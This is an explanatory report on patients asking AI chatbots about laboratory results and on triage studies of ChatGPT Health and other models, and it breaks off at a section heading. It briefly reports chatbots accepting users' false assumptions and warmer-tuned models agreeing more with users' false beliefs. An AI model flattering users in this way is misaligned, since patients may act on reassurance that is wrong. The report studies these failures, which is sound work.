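> *Illustration 2: a possible abnormal rhythm.* Your monitor recorded a heartbeat pattern that may be abnormal. About one in five alerts like this is correct. The monitor can't confirm yours, so please contact your doctor's office today and ask them to check the recording. If you faint, have chest pain or struggle to breathe, call emergency services immediately.

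The "one in five" in the second message could calm a frightened patient, but it could also persuade someone to ignore the alert, which is why the request to call comes immediately after it. The number also has to come from a study of similar people using the same device. DeepRhythmAI's developers could give a physician such a figure for ventricular tachycardia, but OpenAI had none for Fowler's F grade.

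## Patients asking general chatbots about laboratory results and notes

Pasting a blood result or a doctor's note into a chatbot and asking what it means is probably the most common form of unsupervised interpretation. In an early 2026 poll, the health research organization KFF (2026) found that 19% of US adults had used AI in the past year to explain tests, laboratory results or diagnoses. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* puts the share who use chatbots to understand laboratory results at 20%. Among people who had used AI for health, 28% told KFF that a major reason was that they received results before they could discuss them with a clinician.

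Researchers have done little testing of general chatbots on patients' questions about laboratory results and notes. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the queries in health-AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, and found that 5.2% of the queries included laboratory results and 0.6% included text copied from medical records. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks.

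### One note and three chatbots

Salmi, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes*, put patients' questions about one real clinic note to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Salmi's neuro-oncologist wrote the note about Salmi herself, a patient advocate with a brain tumor. The team asked the questions either in the order of the note or in random order, and tried each version with and without the instruction "You are an expert oncologist who specializes in brain cancer."

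Salmi and the neuro-oncologist scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including accuracy, completeness and tone, without knowing which chatbot or wording had produced them. Four of the twelve combinations of chatbot and wording averaged between 4 and 5 on almost every criterion. These were Claude and Gemini with the questions in the note's order, and Claude and GPT-4o with both that order and the oncologist instruction. GPT-4o with that instruction scored highest. All three chatbots did poorly at citing evidence, but the questions hadn't asked them to.

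Salmi told KFF Health News that giving the chatbot a clinician's persona and asking one question at a time made its answers more accurate. The paper supports only the weaker claim that framing affected the scores, and the effect differed by model. Claude's scores were fairly steady, while Gemini's varied a lot. The paper lists significant differences in tone, evidence and consistency across models and framings, but elsewhere reports no significant differences on any criterion. It identifies accuracy differences only between models, with Gemini less accurate than the other two. None of the four versions compared asking questions one at a time with asking them together, so that advice, though sensible, was not tested.

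The doctor and the patient often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.53 for relevance but 0.00 for tone, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With only one doctor and one patient, the disagreement may not reflect a general difference between the two groups, but it is a reason not to let clinicians alone judge the tone of an explanation.

The study gave the chatbots favorable conditions. They had the whole note, and people with brain tumors had helped prepare the questions.

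### When people write their own messages

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested less practiced users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Their Oxford-led trial, published in Nature Medicine, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted websites. Participants read scenarios describing someone's symptoms and history, then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

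Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They chose the level of care no better than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The team searched the conversations to find out where the right answers had gone.

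| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and by at least another 34 points because participants left the condition out of their final answer when one did come up.

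Missing information explains part of the first loss. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Wording also mattered. Two participants described the same brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but only one was correctly advised to seek emergency care. The other, who wrote of a "terrible headache" according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, was told that it might be a migraine and that resting in a dark room would help.

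The second loss occurred when participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions on participants' final lists were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The trial tested symptoms rather than laboratory results. A laboratory value is easier to pass on than a symptom because a patient can copy it exactly, whereas a headache has to be put into words. But the patient still decides which medical history to add, and probably won't know what matters. Patients will also likely find it almost as hard to choose among the explanations a chatbot offers, such as when it lists diet, heavy periods and bowel bleeding as causes of a low blood count.

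The models tested date from 2024. Newer ones would do better without a human user, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether the people using them would benefit. Testing without real people won't answer this, because an LLM playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

### Answers without questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested four public chatbots in late 2024 on 222 short questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?". Unlike a doctor, the chatbots almost never asked for details missing from a question. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified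 physician would write, and unsafe if acting on it could harm someone.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (a few answers from 3.0) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

(Gemini's unsafe rate is calculated from the paper's chi-square statistic, which implies 17 unsafe answers.)

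The most common fault was failing to take a patient's history, which the physicians marked only when it made an answer problematic. When asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods, which can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A recent kidney test result would have changed that advice, but Gemini didn't have one and didn't ask for it.

The chatbots also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked how to treat "pregnancy sciatica", GPT-4o offered ways to relieve it but didn't mention that back pain in pregnancy can be a sign of early labor. A patient who writes "my potassium is high because I eat a lot of bananas" could lead a chatbot to make the same mistake. In the Oxford warmth study, models retrained to be warmer agreed more with users' false beliefs, which suggests that a friendly style could make the problem worse.

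Draelos and colleagues calculate that even a 5% rate would mean over two million unsafe answers a month in the US. This estimate is uncertain because it multiplies the rate by the 43 million people who consult chatbots about health at least monthly, whereas the team deliberately chose questions that ask for advice, as these carry the most risk. Asking what a test result means is a different kind of question. Only one physician judged each answer, and nobody knows how often doctors' own answers would fail the same test. The choice of questions can change such rates substantially. BMJ (2026) describes a study of topics prone to misinformation in which half of five chatbots' answers were problematic.

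### Laboratory cases with the history supplied

Chatbots' scores in laboratory medicine have risen quickly. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* describes an early test in which ChatGPT answered 50.7% of 65 questions correctly. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), two specialists at a Turkish state hospital, gave 100 textbook cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models' main diagnosis fully matched the reference answer in 88%, 84% and 82% of cases, respectively. Raters found advice that was clearly unsafe or clearly contradicted guidelines in 2%, 4% and 5%.

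With 100 cases, an observed rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, so the study is too small to rank the models on safety. The textbook's answers may also have been in the models' training data. The safety count included only obvious dangers, so an answer that sent the patient to a doctor too late could still pass.

The main limitation for patients is that each prompt contained the history, the examination findings and the first test results, and asked for reasoning suited to a senior resident, a doctor well into specialist training. The study therefore measures what the models can do once a clinician has collected the context. Running the same cases with only the laboratory values and a patient's question would show how much of the models' accuracy depends on the history.

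If someone types only "hemoglobin 11.4", the chatbot may not have the laboratory's reference range. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* cites earlier research in which inconsistent ranges contributed to errors and ChatGPT had an "overestimation tendency of 31%". Patients can avoid part of this problem by copying the laboratory's range along with the value.

### Ranking a whole check-up report

A routine check-up can flag many values at once, and explaining each one correctly doesn't tell the patient which to deal with first. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Checkup2Action*, built a dataset to test how well AI systems set such priorities. It contains 2,000 real reports, which average 13 pages and include blood tests, heart tests and scans. Three physicians prepared the reference answers for each report. One summarized it, another checked the summary, and a third refined the list of issues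 drawn from it. The average list has six issues, each with a priority, a department to contact, a time frame, a short explanation and questions for the doctor.

To produce such a list, an LLM has to find the abnormal results, connect related ones that may be pages apart, and judge their urgency together. Xiang and colleagues tested eight models, three of which show the range:

| Model | Share of the physicians' issues found | Priority accuracy for the issues found |
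|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.7% | 71.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.6% | 78.7% |

Claude Haiku's accuracy looks best partly because the measure doesn't count what the model left out. The share of issues found also understates how well all the models did, because the physicians' lists often named a diagnosis, which the models were told not to do, and the matching software could treat the two wordings as different issues.

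Without that ban, GPT-5.1 matched 82.5% of the issues, compared with 52.7% under the ban, but it also made more diagnostic claims, such as "highly suspicious early-stage lung cancer". With the ban, it described the same patient's lung nodule, slightly raised blood marker and family history, and recommended a follow-up scan and a specialist. The explanation given under the ban seems better for someone reading alone, even if it scores lower.

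Three physicians reviewed the model's outputs for 500 reports and considered 84% fully reasonable, 13% slightly off on timing and 3% less appropriate. They assessed priority, department, timing and safety, so they may not have marked outputs down for omitting an issue.

About 1.9% of the issues in the dataset are high priority, or roughly one for every nine reports. A model that never rated an issue as high priority could still score 98% on priority, so overall accuracy is a very poor measure of whether a system would identify high-priority issues.

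### The same hemoglobin in two patients

Xiang and colleagues note that the same flag can be negligible in one context and need prompt follow-up in another. In this invented example, two women each have 11.4 g/dL of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, which is below the laboratory's range of 12.0 to 15.5.

| What a good system should ask | Woman of 34 | Woman of 68 |
|---|---|---|
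| Any black or bloody stools, fainting, chest pain or trouble breathing? | No | No |
| What were your earlier values? | 10.1 three months ago | 13.9 a year ago |
| Is there a known cause, and are you being treated? | Heavy periods; iron tablets for three months | No |
| Which other medicines do you take? | None | Naproxen most days for arthritis |
| Are you pregnant, or have you recently had surgery or given blood? | No | No |

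The question about symptoms comes first because a "yes" would call for urgent care regardless of the other answers. The remaining questions distinguish two results that look identical on the page.

> *Illustration 1: the 34-year-old woman.* Your hemoglobin is still slightly low, but it has risen from 10.1 to 11.4 since you started iron, which suggests the treatment is working. Keep taking the tablets as prescribed, and ask your doctor when to repeat the test. Call sooner if your periods get heavier or you feel more tired or breathless.

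> *Illustration 2: the 68-year-old woman.* Your hemoglobin is only slightly low, but it has fallen from 13.9 to 11.4 in a year without a known cause. One possibility is slow bleeding in the stomach or bowel, which naproxen makes more likely. This test can't show whether that is happening. Please call your doctor's office this week, and ask which tests you need and whether to keep taking naproxen. Get emergency care if you have black or bloody stools, chest pain or trouble breathing, or if you faint.

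A chatbot that received only the number would have to give both women the same advice. "Slightly low and usually not serious" would suit the first woman but falsely reassure the second. If a patient doesn't answer the questions, the safest explanation lists the answers that would make the result more urgent.

The way a patient frames a question can do as much damage as missing facts. An older woman might ask, "My hemoglobin is a bit low, so what should I eat?" A list of iron-rich foods would answer her question but leave unchallenged her guess that diet is the cause. If she also buys iron tablets, they may darken her stools and hide a sign of bleeding.

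### An answer when the clinic is closed

Chatbots answer immediately, even when clinics are closed. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. That share is unsurprising, since a clinic that opens 40 hours a week is closed for 76% of the week. But some people also use chatbots because they have trouble getting care. In KFF's poll, 18% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was the lack of a regular clinician or an available appointment, and 19% said the cost of care was a major reason.

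A worried patient late at night may well be choosing between a chatbot and a patient forum, and the chatbot may be more accurate. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, experts rated the accuracy of answers to kidney patients' questions on a five-point scale. GPT-4o averaged 3.60, which is not a high score, but replies from a patient forum averaged only 2.49.

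Pew Research Center found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information very or extremely helpful and another 48% consider it somewhat helpful, though these ratings are better evidence of demand than of accuracy.

The more convincing accounts of benefit come from cases where the patient then talked to a doctor. Judith Miller, who asked Claude about her carbon dioxide and anion gap, told KFF Health News that it helped her organize her questions, and her doctor ordered an additional test she had suggested. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told PBS that he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI, which he called "an assistant but not an expert".

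Patients are probably safer asking a chatbot for questions to take to a clinician than asking it for answers. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 on drafting such questions from laboratory results, diagnoses and medications. Clinicians found the questions clear but disagreed about how valid and useful they were. The approach also depends on the patient seeing a clinician, and only 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice told KFF that they followed up with one.

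### Privacy of pasted results

HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so it generally doesn't cover a result that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told KFF Health News in 2025 that he knew of no chatbot company that complied with the law. Texas 2036, a policy group, points out that the US has no comprehensive rules on how AI companies store, use or protect such data. Companies commonly train chatbots on users' conversations, although some promise not to use conversations from their health products.

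About 13% of US adults have uploaded medical information such as test results or doctors' notes to an AI tool, according to KFF. Of these, 65% are concerned about the privacy of that information, so many apparently think the explanation is worth the risk. Older people are more reluctant. AARP found that 69% of older adults, including those who don't use AI, were uncomfortable sharing health information or documents with a health chatbot.

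Salmi advises patients to remove their name and Social Security number before sharing results with a chatbot. This helps, but other details in a report can still identify someone. Before using check-up reports for research, Xiang and colleagues also checked for exact dates, image labels, file names and rare combinations of details, and they still won't release the original documents. Patients won't do all these checks, and their chatbot account may carry their name anyway.

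Privacy can also conflict with accuracy. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that answers become more reliable with "the right patient-specific context", and the hemoglobin example shows why. When Xiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 only the plain text of the reports, without the layout or page images, the share of issues it found fell by 8 percentage points. A screenshot preserves the table, but it often includes the patient's name, date of birth and record number. Cropping these out does not make the explanation worse as long as the patient types in their age. The medical history is harder to leave out, because the details that make an answer safer are often the ones a patient would least like a company to keep.

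## The ChatGPT Health triage test: urgent findings and when to seek care

Laboratories keep a list of critical results, which are values so abnormal that the patient may be in danger. US federal rules require laboratories to immediately alert whoever ordered the test. Usually someone at the laboratory phones, reads out the value, has the listener repeat it, and records who took the call and when. The clinician then has to act, which may mean checking the patient's history, asking for a new sample or sending the patient to hospital.

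Immediate release doesn't cancel this call, but the patient may now see the number before the clinician does. Nobody is obliged to act on a portal notification. The patient may ignore it until morning, or open it that evening, ask a chatbot about the result and decide to wait. The laboratory's list consists mainly of single values, so several moderately abnormal results that are dangerous together may not trigger a call at all. In that case, the only safeguard until the clinician opens the inbox is what the patient reads.

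### How Mount Sinai ran the test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the product that graded Geoffrey Fowler's heart, in January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began a three-day test of whether it told people to get care soon enough. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the results that February in the Nature Medicine paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

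The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history. The other added findings such as laboratory values, vital signs and examination results, described as having "just posted to my patient portal". The team ran each of the 60 vignettes (short written cases) under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether barriers such as a lack of insurance or transport made it hard to get care. This produced 960 answers, half of them about vignettes with test results or other findings.

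The prompt asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, a confidence rating and one of four letters:

- A: no visit needed, just keep watch at home
- B: an appointment within weeks
- C: a medical visit in the next day or two (24–48 hours)
- D: the emergency room, immediately

It also told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

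Three physicians, working separately, set the correct level for each vignette using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Their agreement was high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They assigned a single correct level to 30 vignettes and accepted either of two neighboring levels for the other 30. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls them "independent physicians", but their initials in the journal's peer-review file match those of three of the study's authors.

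According to the study's supplement, the team logged the model behind ChatGPT Health as GPT-5 mini with thinking, a smaller version of GPT-5. Users couldn't choose a different model.

### Where the 52% comes from

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition calls for, and over-triage means advising more. The headline rates come from the 30 vignettes with a single correct level:

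| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health was most accurate on cases of intermediate urgency and least accurate on the most and least urgent ones. But its 64 emergency answers were about only two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The team later added four textbook emergencies.

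| Emergency | Under-triage with test results or other findings | Under-triage with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The under-triage rate is 52% without the four textbook cases and 17% (33 of 192) across all six emergencies. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the team chose. Mount Sinai's announcement still says that the tool under-triaged "more than half" of the cases that physicians thought needed emergency care, which is true only if the textbook cases are excluded.

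The 65% over-triage rate includes advice to see a doctor within a few weeks, so it is also less alarming than it sounds. For one home-care patient, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 answers, as many doctors would.

Test results and other findings generally helped, raising accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% and cutting over-triage of home-care cases from 95% to 34%, presumably because normal values were evidence against a serious problem. In the ketoacidosis case, however, they made the advice worse. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room every time when given only symptoms, but advised waiting in 5 of 16 answers when it also had the laboratory values that pointed to the diagnosis. One scenario can't establish a pattern, but this is the failure that matters most for software that explains test results.

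### Naming the danger and advising a wait

In several of these answers, ChatGPT Health identified the problem correctly but chose the wrong level of urgency. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and had slightly high carbon dioxide in the blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and blow off carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described this as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

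In its ketoacidosis answers, ChatGPT Health named "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and described the normal potassium and kidney values as "reassuring". Normal potassium is not very reassuring here, because it can fall quickly once insulin treatment begins. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the model failed to distinguish ketoacidosis, which needs hospital treatment, from ordinary high blood sugar.

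This case was borderline, though, and harder than the phrase "missed ketoacidosis" suggests. The 2024 international criteria require blood ketones of at least 3.0 mmol/L, and either a pH below 7.3 or bicarbonate below 18. The patient's values were 2.8, 7.31 and 18, so they just missed all three limits. Hospital is still the safe choice for someone with type 1 diabetes and these results, because ketoacidosis can worsen within hours.

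A specialist who compared these explanations with the test results would find most of the facts correct. The error is in the advice about what to do next, and a check for fabrications would miss it.

### When someone plays the symptoms down

The study's most quoted statistic after the 52% is an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) for vignettes in which friends or family minimized the symptoms. It applies only to the borderline vignettes. In those, the recommendation differed from that for the basic version of the case four times as often with such a remark (32 of 240 answers, 13.3%) as without one (8 of 240, 3.3%). The odds ratio is larger than four partly because odds ratios exceed ratios of percentages, but mostly because the statistical model compares answers within the same vignette.

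Only 21 of these 40 changes were toward less urgent care, so the remark seems mainly to have made the advice less consistent rather than less cautious. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the two levels the physicians accepted. Where there was one correct level, the remark had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly lower with it (13.4%) than without it (17.9%). Race and gender had no significant effect either, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a meaningful one.

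The team also looked at a banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. In one scenario involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the scenario included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. When the team extended the test to seven scenarios, test results had no consistent effect, but the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 answers and had no clear relation to the severity of the risk. This failure is broader than the one behind the 52% figure, because it occurred across several scenarios and didn't depend on the choice of a letter.

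### OpenAI's reply and a reviewer's objection

OpenAI welcomed the research but said that it didn't reflect typical use and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse. The company told DHInsights that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context through follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai team replied that its vignettes were complete and clearly written, so real messages would probably lead to worse advice.

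One of the journal's reviewers had raised a similar objection before publication. The reviewer thought the prompts didn't represent what patients write, and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and sorting the answers into levels afterward. The team kept the letters because they made scoring reproducible, and added the point to the paper's limitations. The same reviewer noted that the emergency cases covered only two conditions, and that 960 answers don't amount to 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the output.

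### The Australian replication

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) of Macquarie University in Sydney ran the experiment that the reviewer had proposed. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, so they tested five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios. They ran 1,275 trials with exam-style instructions like Mount Sinai's. In another 850, they wrote the messages as a patient might and let the models answer in their own words.

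Accuracy was 63.6% in the matched exam-style trials and 70.1% in the natural ones, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. For asthma messages in realistic patient language, accuracy rose from 48% to 80%. The models recognized ketoacidosis as an emergency every time. To find the cause, the researchers gave each model the same asthma case 25 times with the four letters and 25 times without them.

| Model | Emergency care recommended, letter required | Emergency care recommended, free answer |
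|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In March, the researchers concluded that requiring multiple-choice answers was a main cause of the apparent failures. However, LLMs wrote the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and two LLMs judged the open-ended answers.

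A later version of the paper, from October 2026, adds a test of six models on Mount Sinai's original 60 vignettes, and the result reversed. With every fact kept but the wording changed to sound like a patient, free answers scored 3.1 points *lower* than answers to the original prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now state plainly that their earlier claim, that natural interaction rescues triage, doesn't hold in general. On the four emergency vignettes behind the 52%, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

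| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 20.8% |

The answers behind the 50% were mostly sensible, even though the number seems to confirm Mount Sinai's figure. For the patients described only by their symptoms, the typical answer was to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency room under certain conditions, such as high ketones. Mount Sinai's scale has no step between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the judges recorded "today" as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 sampled answers rated 20 of them safe, and didn't agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. That is one doctor's opinion against three, but it suggests that part of the measured error is disagreement among doctors.

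### What survives

The evidence does not support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The claim rests mostly on one asthma patient, whose correct triage level is open to dispute, and on a triage scale with no option for seeking care the same day.

The ketoacidosis failure is harder to dismiss. With the laboratory values included, all six models in the October test recommended emergency care in every format, so stronger models could evidently get this case right. But the January product, which people were using, gave the wrong advice in 5 of 16 answers about the same values. The answer letters don't fully explain these errors, because some of the written explanations, such as "You should get medical assessment soon," also understated the urgency. The replication didn't include GPT-5 mini, so it can't show whether the model or the format caused the errors.

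OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions is reasonable but unproven, since neither team tested a real conversation. In the October test, 37% of the free answers asked the patient a direct question and 60% made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. That could work well if the patient replies. But a person with diabetes who is told "go now if your ketones are high" needs a ketone meter to know whether to go. In the Oxford-led trial, members of the public using chatbots chose the right level of care less often than the chatbots did alone, so conversation doesn't reliably fix the problem.

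### Later models

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested 11 models on cases that reveal the patient's information in stages. At each stage, the correct response was to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care, which included being seen the same day. The models answered in their own words. The results for three of them, after a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, show the trade-off:

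| Model | Missed urgent cases | Non-urgent cases escalated to urgent | Care recommended when the model should have asked or advised self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |

The model that missed the fewest urgent cases also raised the most false alarms. Only 51 of the test stages were urgent. GPT-5.5 missed five of them (9.8%) and Claude missed seven (13.7%), a difference too small to rank the two. GPT-5.5 also helped build the cases and classified the answers, and the human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee.

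The benchmark is also relevant to OpenAI's defense, because a design that relies on follow-up questions won't help much if the software usually goes straight to advice. When the right step was to ask for missing information, the 11 models did so in only 19% of cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on respiratory questions. Of 50 high-risk cases, 4 were under-triaged by ChatGPT-5.5, 8 by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 by Grok 4.1. These rates are much lower than those the Mount Sinai study found for asthma, but the cases were different, and ChatGPT-5.5's 4 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

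The models' confidence doesn't help identify their errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence each time. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. A hospital therefore can't rely on the model to flag the answers that need a clinician.

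### A potassium of 6.4

A patient opens the portal in the evening and finds a potassium of 6.4 mmol/L, where the laboratory's normal range ends at 5.0. The reading may be false. Red blood cells contain more than twenty times as much potassium as the fluid around them, so if some burst during the blood draw or on the way to the laboratory, the sample can show a high level that the patient doesn't have. If the patient's potassium really is this high, it can disturb the heart's rhythm and even stop the heart, sometimes without warning symptoms. Kidney disease and some blood pressure medicines make a real rise more likely.

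Laboratories often check samples for burst cells and add a note to the result if they find any. A note means that a high potassium reading is more likely to be false, but the patient's potassium may still be high. A reading without a note can also be false, because clenching a fist during the blood draw can raise it too.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 of 100 unexpected results like this come from bad samples. "This is probably a problem with the sample" would then be an accurate statement. If all 100 patients stayed at home because of it, 40 of them would do so with dangerously high potassium. The patient doesn't need to know which explanation is right before acting, because both lead to the same next step, a new blood sample and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. These two invented explanations use the same facts:

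> *Illustration 1: uncertainty as reassurance.* Your potassium is a bit high at 6.4. This often happens when blood cells break during the blood draw, so it may not be a true result. Ask your doctor about repeating the test at your next visit, and go easy on bananas until then.

> *Illustration 2: uncertainty with a clear next step.* Your potassium is 6.4. If this is correct, it is high enough to affect your heart, even if you feel well. A damaged blood sample can also give a high reading, but nobody can tell from this number alone whether that happened. Please go to the nearest emergency department now for a repeat blood test and a heart tracing (ECG). Show the staff this result and a list of your medicines. If you feel faint or very weak, have chest pain or trouble breathing, or notice an irregular heartbeat, call an ambulance instead.

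The second version gives the danger first and mentions the possible sampling problem only after the patient knows why it matters. The sentence "nobody can tell from this number alone" is meant to keep a hopeful reader from assuming the harmless explanation. The message also doesn't claim that the patient is having a heart emergency, because the result can't show that.

A doctor who knows the patient might reasonably choose a less drastic step, such as a repeat sample at the clinic within hours. In their own potassium scenario, about a person with kidney disease and leg cramps, the Mount Sinai physicians allowed for this kind of judgment by accepting either going to the emergency room or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The study therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT Health would have sent that patient to hospital. Software that can't examine the patient or look up earlier kidney tests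 has less basis for choosing the slower option.

### Fixed limits outside the language model

For a result like this, a hospital can use ordinary software to judge urgency by comparing the potassium with a fixed limit before the LLM writes anything. If the value crosses the limit, the patient gets wording that clinicians approved in advance, and the LLM can explain terms but can't change the advice. The same value then always produces the same instruction, unlike the ketoacidosis results in the Mount Sinai test.

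Consistency doesn't guarantee good advice. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with a tool in which a statistical model set the urgency level and an LLM handled only the text. In 20 runs of each of 40 cases, the statistical model always gave a case the same level, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common level for each case 85% of the time on average. But in a larger set of 10,030 emergency visits, the statistical model under-triaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.2.

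That comparison concerned symptoms, which the statistical model received as yes-or-no answers, with anything missing from the notes counted as "no". Software can compare a potassium value with a limit without losing information, so a fixed rule should work much better for results like that. Heerschap and colleagues also used different LLMs in the two tools, so they can't tell which difference caused the gap.

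Fixed limits have two other weaknesses. A laboratory that phones clinicians at 6.5 wouldn't phone about 6.4, though the danger is almost the same. Limits on single values can also miss combinations. The ketoacidosis patient's glucose of 320 mg/dL was high but below the level at which many laboratories would call, and the potassium was normal. The results were urgent because of the pattern of glucose, ketones and acidity in someone with type 1 diabetes.

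One solution is to let the LLM raise the urgency set by the fixed rule but never lower it. If the rule missed 20% of urgent results and the LLM missed 10%, and their errors were independent, both would miss only 2%. In practice the errors would overlap, because both can miss the same unusual case. The combination would also raise more false alarms. If the rule wrongly escalated 1% of harmless results and the LLM 16%, together they would escalate about 17%.

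### Alerting the clinician too

When a hospital's system tells a patient to seek urgent care, it should also alert a clinician, because the patient may be asleep, may not believe the instruction or may be unable to get to hospital. The system should record who has accepted the alert. If nobody responds within a set time, it should alert someone else, and a member of staff should phone the patient. This keeps the most useful part of the laboratory's call, which is that a particular person has to act. The explanation shouldn't say that a clinician knows about the result unless someone has confirmed it, since a patient who reads "your care team has been notified" may well wait for a call.

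A general chatbot normally has no clinician to alert, so it can only act through what it tells the patient. This is a good reason for it to be more cautious than a hospital's own system. It should also give urgent advice before asking about symptoms, in case the patient closes the window without answering.

### The harm of escalating everything

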